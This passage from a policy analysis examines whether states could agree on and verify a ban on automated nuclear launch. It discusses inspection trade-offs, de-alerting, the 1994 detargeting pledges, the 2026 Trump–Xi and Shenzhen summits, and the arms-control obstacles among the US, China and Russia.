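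Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. Reaching Critical Will does not list either among the states that explained their votes, though both spoke on other nuclear resolutions during the same debates. Israel's silence is understandable because it has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on who may launch them.

Under a law North Korea adopted in September 2022, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided beforehand, if an enemy attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces. This may well mean predelegating launch authority to officers, and it is not evidence that North Korea has built a machine to launch the strike. But North Korea would have to explain or amend the law before it could credibly promise human control. The law also makes the threat public,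 presumably to deter an attempt at decapitation.

The states' explanations of their votes suggest that the vote was mostly about who may supervise nuclear command. Four of the nine states that declined to support the resolution had already promised human control in some form, and a fifth stated it as its position while explaining its abstention. None of the explanations from France, Britain, the United States, Russia or India defended letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. An eventual agreement on that narrow point is therefore easier to imagine than the tally suggests. But the nuclear-armed states were unwilling to let the other 184 members of the UN hold them to human control. The paragraph that put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session passed with 104 votes, but eight countries opposed it.

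### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

With the UN route blocked, the United States and China returned to direct talks. After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Washington said both sides had agreed on the name, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Beijing's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference may be about little more than prestige, but it could also affect the agenda, because talks about a future superintelligence might leave out the much simpler software that could enter a warning system now. The next exchange was due by November,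 the month of the summit in Shenzhen.

An incident channel could be useful in a nuclear crisis even though it does not restrict any weapon. If an American warning system malfunctioned and bomber crews started their engines, as happened in June 1980, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Chinese officers drew their own conclusions. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government preparing a real attack would have good reason to offer the same one. The channel would also have to work within minutes, so both sides would need duty officers with the authority to answer. It could not stop an automated system that launched without waiting for officials to talk.

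## Could anyone verify a limit on automated launch?

No government can currently prove to a rival that it has no automated launch system. Inspectors can count missiles, but a program that sends launch orders could run on one ordinary computer. A state that let foreigners search its command network thoroughly enough to find such a program would also show them how to disable the network. Limits on missiles, such as a requirement to store warheads separately, are easier to check. A ban on automated launch could still be worth having without verification, because most states would gain little by breaking it in secret.

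### Why missiles are easier to count than code

Nuclear arms control has used very different kinds of verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) contrast the highly intrusive inspections of the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, with the entirely remote sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that both rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. For example, the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

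Software has no shape or radiation to measure. A satellite can photograph the building that houses a computer, but not the program running on it. A technician can delete the program before inspectors arrive and restore a copy after they leave. Inspectors could learn more by reading the code, but they would also learn which sensors the system relies on, how it authenticates orders and what kind of false data might cause it to make errors.

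Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biological weapons, which a 1972 convention bans without any formal system of verification. They attribute the lack of verification to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of the necessary skills, and the overlap between military and civilian research. Most of this does not apply to nuclear command, which only nine governments possess, but a different form of the overlap does. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe how states want to limit a military technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. In nuclear command, the valuable use is also military. States need radios and computers to carry a president's order, and the same equipment could carry a machine's.

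Fujimoto and Benz add that no method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That is a serious problem for any limit on AI advice. Inspectors looking for automated launch would need to establish only whether any machine can send a launch order without a person, which is a simpler question. They could answer it without understanding how a model reasons, but they would have to find every route an order could take.

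### How much openness can a state afford?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a mathematical model to study the conflict between openness and security. In the model, one state could arm itself, and a second state watches it. In each period, the second state either offers to settle their disputes or does something destructive or expensive, such as attacking or building more weapons of its own. The first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret.

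Let k be the cost of cheating and λ the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given period. Monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the state cooperates. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much better off the cheater would be if it succeeded than if the other state caught and punished it. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, a deal can deter secret cheating if

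[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, multiplied by the most the cheater could then lose. Monitors might detect the cheating before it succeeds, or it might succeed and the new weapon become known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

Suppose that S is 10, k is 1 and an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success. Monitors must then detect at least 89 per cent of attempts if G is 100, and at least 44 per cent if G is 60. If G is 10, the expected gain just covers the cost, and the state will comply even without monitoring.

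More openness raises τ, but the second state also learns where to aim and what the first state lacks. With enough of this information, the second state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the first state. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no inspection arrangement will work.

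The model implies that distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare. If openness did no military harm, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods of history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would discover how few supplies it had. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. The final treaty was much narrower, and at one production plant it relied on a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing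 the technical details of the others.

Iraq is the most useful comparison for nuclear command. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that both hid the programmes and organised his personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The problem would be worse with nuclear command, because inspectors would need to see where leaders would shelter and order retaliation. States that fear decapitation have the strongest reason both to automate launch and to keep inspectors out.

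These cases are good evidence that officials worried about exposing secrets, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can cite secrecy. Panda considers the main obstacles to verification political. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is difficult because hawks on each side demand inspections that the other side cannot safely accept. The INF case gives both views some support. Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their military had been resisting inspections to hide waste and incompetence.

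### A visit to a launch centre

Suppose a state invites foreign inspectors into one of its underground launch centres. Two officers receive a practice order, compare it with the codes in their safe and turn two keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. The hosts have disconnected the missiles, and a light comes on to show that the launch signal was sent. The inspectors then ask for a repeat in which one officer does not turn his key, and the light stays off.

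The visit proves that the equipment in that room needed two people on that day. If the inspectors can also trace the cables from the switches to a silo, they can confirm that the keys belong to a working circuit. This would rule out a crude system in which the launch centre's own computer acts on an order without the crew.

The presence of a two-person launch crew would not prove that a person gave the order. The crew only checks that the codes match, so a computer with access to the codes could compose an identical message, and the officers would turn their keys. They would then have taken part in a launch that neither they nor anyone else had decided on.

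To find out who composes the orders, inspectors would have to trace a message back to the command post that sent it. Along the way they would learn secrets, such as where the bunkers are, which frequencies they use and how they generate codes. Those secrets could help an enemy block or forge orders, and an enemy who could do that might not need to destroy the missiles.

The visit also would not prove that the missiles could be fired only from the launch centre. Perimeter's command rockets and the American airborne command posts could both bypass launch crews, so in 1985 inspectors in either country could have watched a genuine key-turning procedure that a launch did not require. Finding a radio receiver at a silo would not have shown whether a launch was automated, because the order might have come from an American general in an aircraft or from a machine.

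More visits would help against some kinds of cheating. If a state had 45 launch centres and inspectors visited five at random, they would have a 98 per cent chance of visiting at least one automated centre if 23 were automated, and an 11 per cent chance if only one was. But a state could automate the sending of orders by changing only a command post, and inspectors would then find nothing wrong at any of the 45 launch centres.

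Perimeter was normally off, so inspectors visiting on an ordinary day would have correctly found that people were in control. A ban that allowed such a system to exist as long as it stayed off would be almost impossible to verify, because the violation would happen during a crisis, when no government is likely to admit foreign inspectors.

Inspectors who watch officers turn their keys also cannot learn why a leader would order a launch. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe rather than from giving it direct authority over weapons. If a president ordered a strike because of a false AI report, the officers would turn their keys just as they did for the inspectors.

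### What each method could show

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Many of the candidate safeguards would have some engineering value, but all of them leave large gaps in verification. The times in the last column of the table are rough judgements.

| Method | What it would show | What it would expose | Time needed to undo it |
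|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | Data can travel in only one direction through that connection | Part of the network's layout | Minutes to hours, by adding another cable |
| Physical isolation | Analytical software has no connection to launch equipment at the sites visited | Layout of command posts | Minutes to hours |
| Mechanical two-person controls | Two people must act at that launch centre | Wiring and launch procedures | Hours to days, by wiring around the switches |
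| Observed exercises | People carry out the main steps in a rehearsal | Staffing, timing and procedures | None; the next launch can follow other rules |
| Exchanged doctrine | What a government says its rules are | Very little | None; a government can change its rules in secret |
| Cryptographic check of software | A program has not changed since the last check | Little, unless somebody also reads the code | Minutes after inspectors leave |
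| National intelligence | Construction, tests, and intercepted or leaked plans | Nothing that the state chose to reveal | Does not apply |

Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site that draws on reporting by the South China Morning Post, lists the three physical safeguards among current proposals. It is a weak source, but the ideas are familiar from other kinds of secure engineering. A one-way link, or data diode, might have a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with nothing to send light back. Under the proposal, such links, with mandatory human operators, would carry intelligence data to command centres.

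The operator is the more important safeguard because a link from AI software to a command post could deliver the signal that a dead hand needs in order to fire. The diode would usefully stop the software from looking inside the command network or copying codes out of it, but only a person who has to read the report and decide whether to pass it on would stop a false warning from going further.

Inspectors can use a cryptographic check to confirm that a program has not changed between visits, without reading it. The check computes a short fingerprint from the program, and altering even one character changes the fingerprint. Inspectors still would not know what the program does unless someone they trust had already examined it. The check also cannot detect a second computer in the next room, and a rigged machine could run one program while reporting the fingerprint of another.

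Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about verifying limits on AI. He concludes that preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. But his argument concerns AI development that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips. Fujimoto and Benz similarly suggest testing whether limits on computing power could restrain military AI. Neither approach would detect a dead hand built from sensors, a radio link and a few written rules.

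Exercises and exchanges of doctrine are easier to arrange. The European Leadership Network commentary proposes that states voluntarily share with each other their principles for human control and give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. The model is the Vienna Document, under which states in and around Europe share military information and announce major exercises. But observers would see only what the hosts chose to rehearse. Shanahan considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

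Governments would also have to agree on what to look for. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of automation. Inspectors would need such a definition to judge whether a system broke the rules, though it would not be enough to verify compliance.

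Intelligence agencies can look for an automated launch system without the other state's permission, but they can miss a great deal. Perimeter stayed secret throughout the Cold War. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and outsiders discovered it only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. If an automated launch system were discovered at all, it would probably also be through an insider, such as one of the engineers who built it or the officers who maintained it.

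Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state had complied. In principle this avoids the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors to be impartial and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection body in Iraq. Any organisation with access to several countries' nuclear command posts would be a major target for intelligence services.

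The sensor at the INF missile plant suggests a more promising approach, which is to build a device that checks one narrow fact and reveals nothing else. For instance, a sealed mechanical switch on the line that carries launch orders might record that a person had closed it by hand each time an order went out. This would reveal much less than a software inspection, but the state could still build another line without the switch.

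### Limiting the missiles instead

De-alerting means making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a weapon. It works whether a mistaken order comes from a machine or a president. The most drastic version is to remove warheads from missiles and store them in bunkers, where no program can launch them. States can also take out batteries or other parts that a missile needs, or rewrite their war plans so that crews do not train to launch within minutes.

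Such measures have had senior military support. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired the commission that produced Global Zero's *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World’s Nuclear Force Postures* (2015). The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recommended that the United States take its silo missiles off high alert and remove rapid launch from its plans, so that it would not put the missiles back on alert in a crisis.

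Hardware takes longer to restore than software, and the work is easier to see. If a state had 400 missiles and 20 crews, and each crew needed eight hours to put a warhead back on one missile, restoring the whole force would take nearly a week. Satellites would have many chances to photograph the trucks and open silos, whereas a technician could reconnect a computer within an hour.

Inspectors would struggle to confirm full compliance. Warheads are small, and a state might hide spares near the silos. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch: A Case for Unilateral Action* argues that removing warheads or restricting submarine patrols would be very difficult to do transparently and verifiably. Confirming a submarine's location would also reveal it to enemies.

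Partial de-alerting may accomplish little. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, found that limiting each side to about 500 warheads on high alert would not reduce the danger, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike. Russian leaders would still have had about the same reason to launch quickly.

### Could de-alerting start a race?

The main objection to de-alerting is that states might rush to reverse it in a crisis. If one side began returning warheads to its missiles, perhaps only as a precaution, the other could see the trucks carrying them and do the same. The side that finished first would briefly face an enemy that could not fire back with its land-based missiles. Each side therefore has a reason to start early, which is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack playing out over days instead of minutes.

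In the example above, a state with a one-day lead would have 60 missiles ready while its rival had none. Those 60 missiles, with one warhead each, could not destroy 400 silos, but they could destroy a few storage sites that held most of the rival's warheads. De-alerting by storage can create a new target even as it removes the danger of a hasty launch.

Common Dreams (2015) quotes a reply in which American and Russian generals said both countries still had forces designed to survive a first strike, so neither would need to put its missiles back on alert, and "there would be no re-alerting race". This argument is convincing for the United States as long as some of its submarines are safely at sea. It does not apply to a state whose only weapons are in storage sites that an enemy can find. Such a state would do better to disperse its warheads than to gather them in a few depots, although dispersal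 makes compliance harder to check.

Podvig instead proposes giving up on verification because, he argues, verification makes de-alerting ineffective. If each side can see that the other's missiles are out of action, it can also see them being returned to service, which would set off a race to re-alert. A country that secretly removed the batteries from some of its missiles would still be less likely to launch by mistake, and an enemy could never be sure which missiles were disabled. Science for Peace makes a similar argument about a policy of not launching on warning, since an attacker who was unsure whether the policy was real would have less confidence in a first strike.

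Secrecy has its own dangers. In a debate on Arms Control Wonk (2005) about Podvig's idea, one participant objected that American analysts who believed Russia had removed its batteries might mistake unrelated activity in a crisis for an effort to put them back. Openness could then reassure both sides. Another participant worried that a state's order to restore the missiles would lead its own military to believe that leaders were preparing for war, and that units might react in unplanned ways.

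Podvig's approach seems better for a state acting alone, since it can reduce its own risk of a mistaken launch without waiting for anyone. Science for Peace claims that if one side gave up launch on warning, the risk of accidental war would immediately fall by about half. That estimate holds only if both sides are equally likely to make the mistake, but the risk would fall by some amount even if they are not. But secret de-alerting cannot support a treaty, because a treaty requires governments to say what they have done.

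Podvig thinks that repairing Russia's early-warning system would probably make an accidental launch more likely, because Russian leaders have less reason to plan to launch on warning when they cannot rely on the warnings. Schelling, by contrast, had suggested that a rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system. Better sensors do make false alarms less likely, so Schelling's advice makes sense if the rival is determined to launch on warning anyway, but Podvig's makes more sense if the rival could safely wait.

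### The detargeting pledges of 1994

States have before accepted a limit on nuclear software that they could not verify. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would no longer routinely aim strategic missiles at each other. Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia. The United States aimed many of its silo-based missiles at the open ocean, so that one launched by accident would land there.

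Nobody could verify the detargeting pledges, because a missile's target is stored data and the missile looks the same whether it is aimed at Moscow or the Atlantic. The pledges also did almost nothing to slow a deliberate launch, because American crews already set the targets in the last minutes before a launch and restoring the old ones would hardly delay them.

The pledges were still worth making, because they required almost nothing, might have prevented a disaster after a technical accident, and signalled that relations had improved. But they did not protect against a president who believed a false alarm. *Reykjavik Revisited*, a report on de-alerting, distinguishes such "cosmetic" steps from changes that would significantly delay retargeting. For example, a state could remove all target data from its launch centres, so that crews would have to wait for someone to deliver it.

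A ban on automated launch would be of little use unless states kept to it in a crisis, unlike the detargeting pledges, which everyone expected to lapse if war threatened. The temptation to break the ban therefore matters more than the fact that nobody could detect a violation.

### When is an unverified ban worth having?

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out states that would not want the weapon anyway, because they need no deal to forgo it. Most nuclear-armed states may not want automated launch. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. If so, k exceeds λG, the right side of the inequality is negative, and a ban needs no inspectors.

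Such a ban could still matter if a later government became frightened and wanted to automate launch. That government would have to break a formal commitment, and the engineers and officers whose help it needed would have grounds to refuse or to disclose the plan.

A state would gain little by secretly violating a ban on automated launch. A hidden system could not deter anyone, and officers in protected bunkers, whom the ban would allow, could perform most of its functions without the risk of a malfunction. A state that announced its system to make a threat believable would reveal the violation itself. However, a ban would do little to stop a leader from hinting at having such a system and denying it when asked.

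The exception is a government that fears decapitation and does not trust its own officers. G could be large for such a government, and detection would be unlikely. But the other parties would lose little by signing if they had no use for automated launch themselves, because the hidden system would put them at risk of accidental war with or without a ban. Their worst mistake would be to trust the ban enough to attack the state's leadership, expecting no retaliation.

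Punishing a state that broke the limit would be awkward. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes that states generally enforce arms control through reciprocity, because no outside authority can do it for them. A state can respond to a rival's hidden missiles by building more of its own, but responding to automated launch in kind would mainly expose it to malfunctions in two systems instead of one. Sanctions or an end to other cooperation would be more sensible penalties, but states would have to agree on them while the evidence was probably still in dispute.

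The Biological Weapons Convention shows how an unverified ban can fail. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and Soviet cheating did not persuade it to build them again. An unverified ban is safest for states that would give up the weapon anyway, but it does little to protect them from a state that secretly keeps it.

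This reasoning does not apply to every proposed ban. A state with vulnerable silos might save hundreds of missiles by breaking a promise not to launch on warning, and its rivals could not know beforehand whether it would. Secretly breaking a ban on AI advice could bring small advantages every day, so many governments might be tempted. The limit on launching without a human decision depends less on inspectors than the other proposed limits do.

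The calming effect of such a ban is less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of one another's nuclear weapons, and Panda notes that governments find it harder to dismiss the worst case when a technology's possible consequences are graver. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recommends judging the recent US–China understandings on AI as confidence-building measures, because they have no means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, an unverified ban succeeds if it makes each side somewhat less likely to misread the other, even if neither fully believes it.

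A ban could also begin with weak verification and strengthen it later. Baker recommends first building an incomplete verification system whose gaps states can close quickly if the political will appears. For automated launch, that system might start with an agreed definition of human control, notice of exercises and a few visits to launch centres. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, so even those visits would need a new agreement.

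## What political obstacles stand in the way?

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Newspapers had reported that the leaders might also commit to limits on AI in nuclear command, but their declaration does not mention AI. Most of the obstacles to such limits are older disputes about the size of arsenals, vulnerable missiles and missile defence. These disputes mainly block a ban on launch on warning, or any limit that needs inspectors. A joint promise never to launch without a human decision faces fewer obstacles, and of the three countries, only Russia has not already made such a promise.

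### The attempt in Shenzhen

About a week before the summit, Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported that officials from the three countries had spent weeks trying to settle an agenda, according to VietTimes' *Ông Trump, ông Tập và ông Putin có thể cùng bàn cách*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that working groups had discussed AI in important weapons systems and that the talks might lead to a joint commitment on AI in nuclear arsenals. One source called the subject a fairly safe choice, though not a new one, because it fitted the governments' existing policies.

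The governments themselves confirmed much less. China's foreign ministry said it was in touch with Moscow and Washington about a meeting, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that "a broad range of issues is possible". According to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*, these statements confirmed consultations about the format and agenda, but no agreed document. Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that even the format was in dispute, with Beijing wanting each leader to read out a prepared statement and Washington wanting a freer discussion.

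Only the last of the four points in the official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons. In that point, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they give no date. The newspaper's sources had predicted the sentence about nuclear war, which makes the rest of their account somewhat more credible, but the three governments had used that sentence before. The public record does not show whether anyone drafted a sentence on AI or why the final text has none.

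Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, which leaves open whether they meant nuclear command. China's foreign minister promised further working-level coordination, and Trump was due to see Xi again within weeks at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. The European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis *From declaration to feasibility*, published after the summit, still treats the nuclear dialogue as something for the future.

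### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed.

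The end of New START mainly blocks limits that require counting hardware, such as an agreement to store warheads away from their missiles. The treaty provided inspections, data exchanges and counting rules, which negotiators would now have to agree on again. Its end is less of an obstacle to a ban on automated launch, because the treaty never covered how the United States or Russia decides to launch.

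ECFR suggests that all three powers could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might accept this because, according to the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, it is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it fills every launcher it has. But ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without verification. The limit also would not affect how quickly the three powers could launch the weapons they kept.

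A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment". A president can avoid the Senate by making a political promise, as Biden did with Xi in 2024, but the next president can drop it.

### China's smaller arsenal

Trump has sought three-way arms-control talks with Russia and China since his first term. China says the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" to cut their arsenals first. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 in each of the American and Russian stockpiles.

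China's argument is reasonable as an objection to numerical limits. A cap that preserved today's ratio would make China's inferiority permanent, and inspections would expose more of a small force than of a large one. Washington can answer that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos, and SIPRI thinks it could have at least as many ICBMs as Russia or the United States by about 2030. The dispute has little bearing on automated launch, since a country with 620 warheads has as much reason to fear a rival's malfunction as a country with 4,000.

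China's silos give it a reason to resist a ban on launch on warning, because an enemy could hit missiles in silos more easily than missiles on trucks.

China would rather have the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If everyone believed the promise, it would help in a false alarm, because officers would consider an attack less likely from the start. ECFR notes that critics consider the proposal unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. It also conflicts with American promises to protect allies, which rest partly on the threat to use nuclear weapons first. A no-first-use pledge would still permit a machine to retaliate for nuclear explosions without a human decision, so it could not replace a rule on human control.

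Talks with China also break down over other disputes. In November 2023 American officials asked Chinese officials for more openness about nuclear forces. The talks reportedly made little progress, and China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 the United States accused China of secret nuclear tests. China denied the charge, and the organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty could not confirm it, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

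The South China Morning Post's sources said that Beijing had proposed nuclear transparency as a topic for Shenzhen, as a milder alternative to full talks on strategic stability. If they were right, China was moving towards what Washington had wanted in 2023. That would be compatible with Peskov's statement, reported in Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), that China opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda.

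### Decapitation, prompt launch and missile defence

Russia's fear of a decapitation strike gives it a reason to keep Perimeter. A ban on launching without a human decision might allow the system if the bunker crew could refuse to launch. But other countries would ask how Perimeter works, and an honest answer could help an enemy disable it. Fear of decapitation is therefore a strong obstacle to any ban that covers the whole command system, such as a ban on AI in NC3, and a prohibitive one if the ban includes inspections.

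Russia has less reason to refuse a simple promise of human control, since its missile commander called replacing a human impractical in 2024. But VietTimes reports that Moscow opposes commitments that could restrict its military freedom of action and has not publicly backed the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on human control.

The United States has been unwilling to give up the ability to launch quickly. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. American submarines would allow a president to wait, but governments of both parties have kept the option to fire the ICBMs before they are hit, and some senators from the states that host these missiles strongly defend them. This resistance blocks a ban on launch on warning and most forms of de-alerting, but not a ban on automated launch, because American procedure already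 requires the president's decision.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a STRATCOM symposium in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. An administration that is looking for more nuclear options is unlikely to give up the option to launch on warning, even though it could pursue Colby's policy without it, since a limited strike need not be launched within minutes of a warning.

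Missile defence gives Russia and China a reason to fire early. In January 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a system of air and missile defences that SIPRI says could cost an estimated $1.2 trillion. According to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*, the two countries issued a joint statement that May saying the plan upsets the balance between offensive and defensive weapons and criticising its provision for disabling missiles before launch.

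An attacker's missile defences matter a great deal to a country deciding whether to wait before launching. Suppose the country has 300 missiles in silos and an attack would destroy 90 per cent of them. Thirty would survive, and if the attacker's defences can shoot down 25 of those, five would get through.

| | Missiles that get through without defences | Missiles that get through with defences |
|---|---|---|
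| The country launches on warning | 300 | 275 |
| The country rides out the attack | 30 | 5 |

The defences stop a twelfth of the country's retaliation if it fires early, but five-sixths if it waits. A country that expected to face such defences would find it much harder to accept a ban on launch on warning, or to store its warheads away from its missiles.

Supporters of missile defence can reasonably argue that it would help with small attacks. Interceptors might stop a single missile fired by mistake, and a president warned of two incoming missiles could rely on them instead of retaliating. Interceptors would offer much less reassurance if a false warning showed 200 missiles. Golden Dome is still largely a plan, but Russia and China will probably prepare for it before anyone knows how well it works, because new missiles take years to build.

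### Rivalry over AI

War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the United States and China are reluctant to give up any military use of AI because neither yet knows which uses will prove most valuable. It quotes Trump as saying of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins." Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve dominance, and says that AI safety should not become an excuse for trade barriers.

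Rivalry over AI blocks bans on AI advice and on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), because the same models can serve intelligence analysis and conventional planning. Automated launch does not require AI, so this rivalry is a poor reason to reject a ban on it. Leaders who think of AI mainly as a race may overlook the difference between these bans. The Irregular Warfare Center cites analysts who noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which is about winning the race, does not address how its policies apply to nuclear command.

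Many people also argue that AI changes too fast for diplomats to regulate. Perry World House considers this problem real but often overstated, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that will stay unsettled for years. It adds that companies have already published some of their standards and testing methods, which governments could cite in an agreement without revealing secrets. Its argument is convincing for software that an armed force has to buy, test and connect to its networks, but less so for a language model that a staff officer uses to summarise a report, which could affect a nuclear assessment without any formal decision to adopt it.

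The arms-control department of China's foreign ministry handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times, whereas the United States divides AI policy among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. American negotiators may therefore need several agencies to agree on a position before they can offer one.

### Nuclear-armed states outside the talks

Russian officials have previously insisted that any multilateral arms-control talks include Britain and France. Both have resisted, arguing, as China does, that their arsenals are small. In March 2026 President Macron announced an increase in France's arsenal, and neither country now publishes the total size of its arsenal. Russia can reasonably count British and French weapons on the American side, so the two countries' absence from talks makes a three-way limit on numbers harder to reach.

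By SIPRI's figures, a deal among the United States, Russia and China would cover nearly nine-tenths of the warheads in military stockpiles, but it would leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. India and Pakistan have very little warning time. India is also developing missiles that can reach all of China, so Beijing might refuse to give up launch on warning unless India did too. A ban on automated launch depends less on outsiders, because each member would gain from it regardless of who else joined.

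### Steps that need less trust

Governments can take some precautions without a treaty or inspectors. A fair way to judge each precaution is by what it would do in the first ten minutes of a false alarm. On Blair's timeline, those minutes include the first assessment and the president's briefing, but end before radars have confirmed anything. The precaution's effect depends on whether the alarm was set off by a real rocket, as in Russia in 1995, or reports missiles that do not exist, as in 1980 and 1983.

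| Step | A real rocket looks like an attack | The missiles do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of launches | Officers can match the rocket to a notice within minutes | No help |
| Hotline | The other side can explain the launch, if somebody answers | The other side can deny having fired, but so could an attacker |
| AI-incident channel | Helps only if AI was involved in the launch | The other side can admit that its software disrupted the warning network |
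| National fail-safe review | Crews may have better instructions for checking notices | Earlier repairs may prevent the alarm or expose it sooner |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on nuclear command | No direct help | Makes it less likely that an AI system caused the fault on its own |
| Ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | No AI system retaliates by itself, but a person still might | The same |

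Advance notice of launches is probably the easiest of these to agree on. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do China and Russia, but the United States and China do not. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the lowest-hanging fruit if the leaders at Shenzhen wanted a substantive result.

China has rejected calls to commit itself to giving notice of missile tests, though ECFR reports that it voluntarily notified the United States and other countries of its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. VietTimes says critics accused it of ignoring the usual practice in the 2026 test. Both accounts could be true if China gave notice late or to only some governments. A formal agreement would settle which governments must be notified and when, but each government would still have to pass the notice on to its radar crews, which Russia failed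 to do in 1995. An attacker could also announce a false test as cover, but notice of one rocket would not disguise an attack with a hundred.

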